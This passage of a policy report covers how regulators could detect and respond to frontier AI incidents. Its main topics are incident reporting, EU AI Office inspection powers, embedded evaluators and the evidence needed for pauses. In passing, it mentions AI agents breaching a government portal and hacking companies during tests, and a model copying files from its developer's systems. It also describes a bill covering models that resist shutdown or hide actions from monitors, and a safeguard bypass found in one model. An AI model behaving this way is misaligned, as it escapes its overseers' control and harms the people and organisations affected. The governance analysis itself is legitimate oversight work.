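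| December 2023 | Recall | Hundreds of crashes, and tests of how Autopilot monitors drivers | about 2.03 million |
| April 2024 | Query into whether the recall worked | Crashes in cars that already had the update | about 2.03 million |

Eleven crashes among 765,000 Teslas in three and a half years prove very little by themselves. These stood out because each happened at a scene with emergency vehicles, and many of the scenes were marked by flashing lights or flares. NHTSA treated the pattern much as a drug regulator treats a safety signal.

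By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

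Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall, a software update that added warnings and checks. The update was cheap to deliver, which probably made Tesla more willing to accept the recall without a court ruling. The update may have been inadequate. NHTSA later listed 20 crashes in updated cars and objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

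Drivers kept using Autopilot throughout the 28 months between the first inquiry and the recall. That would be far too long to wait after the first sign that a frontier model might cause a catastrophe.

The counts were also incomplete. Tesla learned of crashes mainly through data its cars sent when an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes. Other manufacturers received even less data from their cars, so comparing reported crashes by brand would have penalised the company with better monitoring. AI developers that log more of what their models do will face the same problem.

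In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars. A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights.

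In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding that the company had filed some reports several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Waymo's driverless taxis show the limits of an order that covers only crashes. In September 2025 a video showed one of them driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo had no duty to report this because there was no crash, but media coverage led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation the next month. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted about 20 similar violations, some after Waymo had changed the software, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026. A few days later NHTSA opened an inquiry after a single crash, in which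 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

NHTSA can follow up on a report by demanding answers and ordering a recall. A report under the frontier AI laws may lead to no further action. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports and publishes an anonymised annual summary. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, but its reporting provisions contain no power to demand further documents and no duty to act. The bill's separate emergency power is covered later, in the discussion of pauses. The AI Office has more options, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents.

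### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether criteria of this kind pick out the right incidents. Their own framework decides whether an incident needs an international response, which is a later step than a developer's first report. They started from 27 possible factors in AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

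1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
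6. Does containing the harm require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there permanent damage that also affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, without proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this rule from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They think it is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. A stolen model fits these conditions, because its developer may see the theft but not what the thieves do next.

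They then applied the framework on paper to ten incidents, using the evidence available at different times. Five would have led to escalation, two to a milder alert, and three to no action.

The criteria worked most clearly for a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude, which triggered immediate escalation. The near-miss criterion also worked as intended. Researchers had found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million login tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Little harm had occurred, but the potential harm was large enough to trigger an alert.

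Harms that build up from many small events were harder to assess. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak. In another, roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, by OpenAI's figures. Neither case would stand out to an assessor who looked at a single image or conversation, so neither would have been escalated without the fourth criterion.

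Gomez and colleagues' account of these two cases is not quite consistent, though. They report that the combined harm passed the severity test, but also that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions. The escalations therefore seem to have depended more on the assessors' judgment than the flowchart suggests.

One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had disrupted. Nobody had confirmed whether AI had helped the suspects, so the framework dropped the case at the first question. That seems backwards in a staged scheme, because doubt about the cause is a reason to ask the developer for the relevant conversations. A doctor can likewise report a suspected side effect without knowing that the drug caused it.

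Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current laws:

- Some triggers wait for confirmed harm even when the danger comes earlier.
- Assessors consider incidents one at a time.
- Developers cannot test some legal terms against their own data, such as an infringement of fundamental rights.
- The rules assume separate events, although some harms are continuous.

One proposal is to treat continuous harms as banks treat fraud. Banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would similarly report an abnormal rise in signs of distress among users. This requires agreed categories and a reliable baseline, neither of which exists yet.

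The test is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot show how accurate the criteria are. The same team designed the framework and judged the results, without an independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. All ten cases were already notable, so the test does not indicate how many trivial incidents the criteria would flag.

### Too many reports or too few

In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, a low reporting threshold would mostly add false alarms. If developers reported every alert that passed screening, and not only those that a full inquiry confirmed, the regulator would receive about 98 more reports, of which roughly one would be a real case.

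These numbers alone would hardly justify the lower threshold. The stronger argument for early reporting is that the comparison assumes the developer will investigate quickly, competently and honestly, against its own interest. Recent experience gives little support for that. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

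A short first notice would make early reporting easier. It could give the date, the model, what the developer saw and what it does not yet know, and a fuller report could follow. Like the EU's Code, the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow developers to submit incomplete facts and add to them later. Regulators can also make the first notice less threatening. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

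GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would test legal protection for candid early reports. The bill's definition of a near miss is a good starting point. It covers cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and was avoided only through luck or someone else's actions, so a developer would not have to report every attempt that its own safeguards stopped.

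Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could base regulation or enforcement on it. There are exceptions for preventing a danger to the public and for enforcing the reporting duty. Officials could therefore rely on a report to contain a dangerous model, but would need independent evidence to fine the developer for the underlying incident. This fits a staged scheme because a report based on weak evidence should support protective measures but not punishment.

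But this protection is broader than the one pilots get, because it has no exception for deliberate conduct or for incidents that injure people. A developer could also argue that investigators found their independent evidence only by following leads in the report. Protecting only prompt reports of inadvertent incidents, as the FAA does, would keep most of the incentive to report and remove the worst of these problems.

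The other incentive to report is the penalty for not reporting. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that concealed an incident for 60 days after the deadline would risk a penalty of up to $60 million. If it thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be at most $6 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

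Raising the chance of discovery may therefore achieve more than raising the fine. NHTSA can compare a carmaker's reports with police records, news stories and complaints from drivers. A model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems may leave no trace anywhere else, so whistleblower protections and preserved logs are much more important. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must keep, and that duty should also cover incidents they decide not to report.

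## What evidence opens a developer's records and models to inspection

Developers sometimes give regulators their logs and other records voluntarily, but a developer with something to hide has good reason to refuse. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, has been able to compel developers to hand over records. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

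### The EU's legal test at each step

| Step | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Information request for the scientific panel | One third of the panel, then the AI Office and the Commission | The information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's task |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk |
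| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or systemic risks need investigating |

The Commission needs the least evidence to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, plus any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It does not have to suspect the developer of anything, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

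Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, but only if the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office doesn't have to wait for an alert.

The alert is the first step in the scheme that requires suspicion. The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, may issue one under Article 90 if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The wording resembles the standard for a traffic stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the members to agree, which means 31 of the present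 60.

Requesting information from a developer takes fewer votes. Twenty members can authorise a colleague, the rapporteur, to make the request through the AI Office. The rapporteur has to show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse. Three members can prompt a hearing with outside parties, and the panel must publish the hearing's conclusions.

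The panel sensibly needs more support for heavier steps, but only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the developer sends back. A majority of 31 would include at least 28 people who had not seen the documents and were relying on their colleagues' account of them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it also makes the vote less informative than it looks, because the judgments of experts who have read the same summary are not independent evidence.

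After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can delay the start of this period by asking the panel for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office may respond to even a grave alert with only a letter of questions. The European Commission's description of the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, but no qualified alert.

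The unexplained log of copied files would easily pass the first of these tests. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could reasonably need the log to judge whether the company was doing so. The log alone probably falls short of a "concrete identifiable risk", since nobody yet knows what happened. But if the company's answer did not explain what happened, the information would be insufficient, and the AI Office could test the model without first showing that it was dangerous.

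### What inspectors may see

The Act mentions access through an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and it can make these requests before opening formal proceedings against the developer.

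The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the inspectors' questions might train the model to answer them well. But the same logs would help show whether an inspector, or somebody using an inspector's account, had copied the weights. Having a third party keep a log that the developer could not read during the test would solve both problems.

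The legal test for access this deep is surprisingly loose. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", whereas the panel must show that even a request for documents does not exceed what it needs. EU institutions have to act proportionately in any case, so a court could strike down an excessive demand. It would still be better if the Commission had to explain, each time it asked for weights, why a lesser form of access would not be enough.

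Article 92 may also not cover unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the model that copied the files was an unreleased prototype, its developer could argue that Article 92 doesn't apply. The Commission could answer that the prototype is an early version of a product it does supervise, or ask about the company's safety procedures instead. But a regulator should be able to investigate problems early without first having to win that argument.

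The Commission can appoint outside experts as inspectors, who must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contract they have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is reasonable but awkward to apply, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often work with the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

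### The first requests, August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short.

Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after those powers took effect, each titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, as the Commission confirmed in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, but Borak (2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia.

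Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A larger group received questions about copyright.

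The two sets of questions had different triggers. Virkkunen said that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. It is easy to check whether a public document is missing, and the risk of a false alarm is low. Developers do not seem to have needed a similar failing to receive the safety questions. Some leading developers did not receive them because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

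Christoph had asked in May whether the AI Office should question every company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as a matter of routine, or wait for a specific failure. Routine questions establish a baseline early. If the office had waited, developers would have learned that nobody would look until something went wrong. The August round was closer to routine questioning, and this was the right choice because a large company can answer a question about security procedures with little effort and the regulator had almost no basis for comparing the companies.

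A company that ignores a simple request can expect a second one, and only then risks a fine for not answering.

The AI Office has also opened three channels for evidence from others, listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can complain about the AI systems the office supervises. People who work with a developer can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on somebody else's model can report that model's developer.

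The AI Office needs staff to read these reports. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

### Reports without investigators in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would require reports, but one critic of the bill points out that it would give officials no power to investigate them. The critic adds that aviation has a separate board that can compel evidence after a crash.

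The bill does require private inspection. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the very largest, perhaps five companies, would have to retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. Neither requirement would depend on an incident. But the official who received a report about copied files could not ask for the log, and the auditors who could see it would be working under contract to the developer. A power to demand the records behind a reported incident would largely solve this problem with little added burden, because the report already justifies the request.

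### Access without suspicion

Audits of this kind differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how far an outsider's conclusion can be trusted. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second level for the most advanced ones in the near term. The upper levels depend on techniques that still need development.

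The scale shows how far a clean audit can be trusted. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can find honest mistakes but is unlikely to find a log the company has hidden.

The timing of inspection matters as well as its depth. Outside testers have often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in those procedures. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about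 timing seems right.

Two developers have since given evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

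That right mattered for the first report produced under the new access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers would have particular reason to want the redacted evidence, because METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

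OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

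OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but also finds that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

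A month before METR embedded evaluators at Anthropic, Gyges (2026) objected to the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR's published limits and redaction notices make its work more credible, but they could not stop Anthropic from ending its access if METR found something the company badly wanted to hide, whereas an order under Article 92 could compel access. The two kinds of access complement each other, since embedded evaluators know where to look and the AI Office can require the company to cooperate. If the AI Office needed the redacted evidence to assess compliance, it could request it from Anthropic under Article 91, because a redaction from a public report does not bind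 a regulator.

### The case for asking before there is proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the broader argument for access on weak evidence. They were responding to calls for governments to delay regulating AI until they had strong evidence of harm. They agree that evidence should guide policy, but argue that requiring a high standard of proof for every measure prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that would meet it.

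Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, through duties such as registering models, admitting outside assessors, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They reason that lawmakers see a skewed sample of the evidence, because companies control much of it and choose what to disclose, and because researchers find it easier to study harms that they can measure and that have already occurred. A lack of proof is therefore weaker evidence against a new danger than against a familiar one. If lawmakers wait for proof before requiring anyone to investigate, the sample stays skewed.

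They also cite tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic. The examples are weak support for acting early in general because both dangers turned out to be real, and a fair test would also include warnings that proved unfounded.

Even without the history, the earlier calculation of when an inquiry is worth opening supports the argument. By the same calculation, a duty that produces documents nobody can use isn't worthwhile, however little evidence it requires. Christoph warns that the EU's scheme could end up producing such documents.

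### What the objections reach

Developers have four main reasons for wanting a higher threshold, and they apply to different kinds of access.

Trade secrets are a good reason to limit publication but a weaker reason to keep out inspectors who have a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's conduct supports this distinction, since it let METR see material that it would not let METR publish. The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, so a regulator should take only the records it needs.

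The security of model weights is a more serious concern, because a stolen copy cannot be recalled. In the earlier arithmetic for inquiries, a request that imposed a burden of 0.01 units was worthwhile if the chance of a real problem was about 0.4%. Suppose instead that inspectors take a copy of the weights away, the chance of theft is 1 in 100, and a theft would do 40 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.4 units, and the threshold rises to about 5%. If they examine the weights on the developer's premises and the chance of theft falls to 1 in 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.7%. The numbers are invented, but judging by this example, where and how an inspection takes place may matter more than the strength of the suspicion behind it. The security objection hardly applies to logs and written answers.

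Cost is mainly an objection to demands that are as broad as the search in *Twombly* or that never end. Permanent inspectors are expensive for everyone, which is a reason to limit them to the few companies that train the most capable models.

A fishing expedition is a search without a definite question, made in the hope of finding something incriminating. The law firm Orrick (2024) looks to the Commission's antitrust investigations for lessons about its AI powers, and one antitrust case suggests that developers have some protection against such searches. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a long and detailed information request to a cement maker because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely. The AI Act also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request, which gives developers a similar ground for complaint. The objection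 that a request is a fishing expedition is strongest when a regulator singles out one company and weak when every company gets the same questions.

Put together, these arguments support a different amount of evidence for each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Main cost | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions to all frontier developers | Some staff time | None about the individual company |
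| Records of one event | Staff time and a few secrets | One unexplained event |
| Tests of the model through an interface | Staff time on both sides | An answer that leaves the main question open, or a place on a routine schedule |
| Weights and internal systems, on site | Secrets and a small risk of theft | Facts pointing to a specific danger that records and ordinary tests cannot settle |
| A copy of the weights, off site | A larger risk of theft | The same, plus a good reason why on-site work would fail |

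Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's argument is strongest in the first three rows. It weakens further down, because inspection becomes more burdensome and lighter steps may already have answered the question.

### Whether routine inspection replaces the threshold

Evaluators who are inside a company all year may still need specific evidence before they inspect its records and models more closely. American traffic law makes a similar distinction. The deputy in *Glover* needed reasonable suspicion to stop one truck, but in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court let police stop every driver at a drunk-driving checkpoint without any suspicion. The stops lasted about 25 seconds on average, and two of the 126 drivers were arrested. The Court added, though, that police might need suspicion of a particular driver before holding that driver for more extensive tests.

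Routine inspection of AI developers should work in much the same way. It needs no investigation threshold as long as it is brief or predictable, has a fixed purpose and treats comparable companies alike. A threshold applies again when inspectors want to go beyond the agreed scope, which would happen quite soon at OpenAI and somewhat later at Anthropic. It also applies whenever a regulator with 40 safety staff has to choose which of several unusual events to pursue.

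Unlike an inquiry triggered by an alert, routine access shows how often strange behaviour occurs at companies where nobody has raised an alarm, which helps supply the missing base rates. It also weakens the incentive to log less, because inspectors will come even without an alert and will ask why the records are thin.

More inspection also produces more false alarms. Embedded evaluators will see many unexplained log entries, most of them harmless, and someone has to decide which ones to report to a public authority. A rule could borrow the reporting standard in the FRONTIER Act, so that evaluators would notify the regulator once they knew facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a serious incident had occurred, whether or not the company agreed. Their contracts would have to exempt these notices from redaction and delay.

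## What evidence justifies a pause or restriction

An authority has to decide whether to stop a model before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Inspectors could study a log of copied files for months while the model keeps running, but a dangerous model may do damage in that time. Some of the damage may be permanent, since nobody can recall a model whose weights have spread to outside servers. Stopping a harmless model, however, costs the developer sales and deprives users of a tool they may depend on.

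The authority can lift a pause, which is the main reason to require less evidence for a pause than for a fine. But some of the harm from a pause remains after it ends, as it did after the 2021 vaccine pause, and how much remains depends on what the authority stops.

| What stops | Cost if the model is harmless | Risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Idle computers and lost time, though engineers can resume from a saved copy | The finished model may have abilities that its developer cannot contain |
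| Internal use | Slower research and engineering | The model may damage or escape from the company's systems before outsiders know it exists |
| Release | Delayed sales, but users lose nothing they already had | If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back |
| A model already sold | Sales, reputation and disruption for everyone who relies on it | Harm continues among all its users |

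Evidence for a pause is usually weakest when pausing would disrupt the fewest people. Tests of a half-trained model don't reliably predict how the finished one will behave, whereas a model on sale has a long record of behavior to examine. An authority that required equally strong evidence at every stage would hardly ever stop a training run.

The pause also has to stop the activity through which the harm would occur. If the model copied the files during internal use, delaying its release would not stop it from copying them again.

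### What the laws and bills require

The European Commission already has legal powers to restrict general-purpose models. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create emergency powers. Both bills were introduced on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the second.

| Power | What the authority must establish | Time limit in the provision |
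|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93: mitigation | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, after an evaluation | None |
| AI Act, Article 93: restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None |
| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3): interim measure | Urgency, and a prima facie finding of infringement | None |
| FRONTIER Act: provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days |
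| FRONTIER Act: final order | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable |
| AI Kill Switch Act: emergency order | A "covered incident" has occurred | None |

Read literally, Article 93 of the AI Act sets a stricter test for requesting better safeguards than for having a model withdrawn. The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious cause for concern before it requests safeguards, but it can have the model withdrawn whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, on grounds of proportionality, but lawmakers should still write the stricter test into both provisions. Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

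The European Commission can act faster through interim measures. Under its July 2026 regulation, it can order them before it opens formal proceedings and use them to keep a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

Besides danger, the Commission must provisionally find that the developer broke the law. In practice, danger and illegality may be hard to separate, because a company that could not explain the copied files might already appear to have breached its duty to manage systemic risks. The Commission would then rely on gaps in the company's safety work, which are easier to prove than the danger itself.

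EU antitrust law has a similar test for interim measures, which the Commission has rarely used. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years. Antitrust orders must apply for a specified period, but Article 5(3) has no such requirement. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions about model evaluations and the procedure for fines.

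The FRONTIER Act is much more precise about timing. The US Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. A final order would need a written statement of the facts and reasons, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

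At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Section 8 does not define the phrase. US procurement rules use it as the standard for suspending a government contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. Excluding a contractor for a longer fixed period requires proof that misconduct is more likely than not. If courts adopted the procurement definition of "adequate evidence", the burden on the government would be fairly light.

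The developer would also be arguing before the official who issued the order, or someone that official chose. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Forty-five days is a long time to stop a company's main product without outside review, so a judge should be able to examine the order within a week or two.

"Imminent" may be a weaker limit than it sounds. The summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that might help someone build a weapon next year arguably poses a present risk, even though the harm is distant. The potential event must still involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

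Lieu's bill depends on what has already happened. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after a model:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that it would not cover a model with an alarming capability but no incident. It is also broader, because a model that pursued a trivial unintended goal could qualify, although the response would have to be proportionate. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. If files were copied in a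 test, the developer could argue that the government had no power to act, even if the copying showed that the test environment had failed.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. It should instead be granted automatically, because the government has chosen to act and should be able to explain why.

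As of December 2026 neither bill is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the chance to act before the midterm elections "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited President Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on kill switches were still in committee as members looked ahead to the Congress that convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

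### The June 2026 restrictions on Claude

The US government has already restricted two frontier models without either bill. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model could identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

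The controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic made the models available again.

The report was stronger evidence than an unexplained log, because researchers had shown a specific weakness that others could try to reproduce. It did not show that anybody had used the bypass to attack a real target. The weakness alone seems enough to demand an urgent repair, and perhaps a brief restriction if criminals were likely to find the same method. It is harder to see why the report justified restricting Mythos 5 too, since Anthropic's explanation concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

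The case also shows how a partial restriction can turn into a complete one. Officials weighing a restriction need to know what the developer will have to switch off, and they can find out by asking. Lieu's bill could help because it would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, users or patterns of use.

The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether this would have prevented the June controls, because officials could have said they were responding to a lesser danger and still used export law. A strict procedure for the worst risks thus gives officials a reason to understate a risk.

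### What makes companies stop

Developers have been willing to act on inconclusive evidence when the precaution imposed little burden. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against the model being stolen or helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, explained that the company had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

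OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability even though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies in effect put the burden of proof on themselves, since they responded to doubt by adding protections. Neither had to stop selling its model, and the restrictions affected only a small share of ordinary use.

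Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Strong evidence of danger might therefore not trigger a pause if a competitor were ahead.

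OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. But the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

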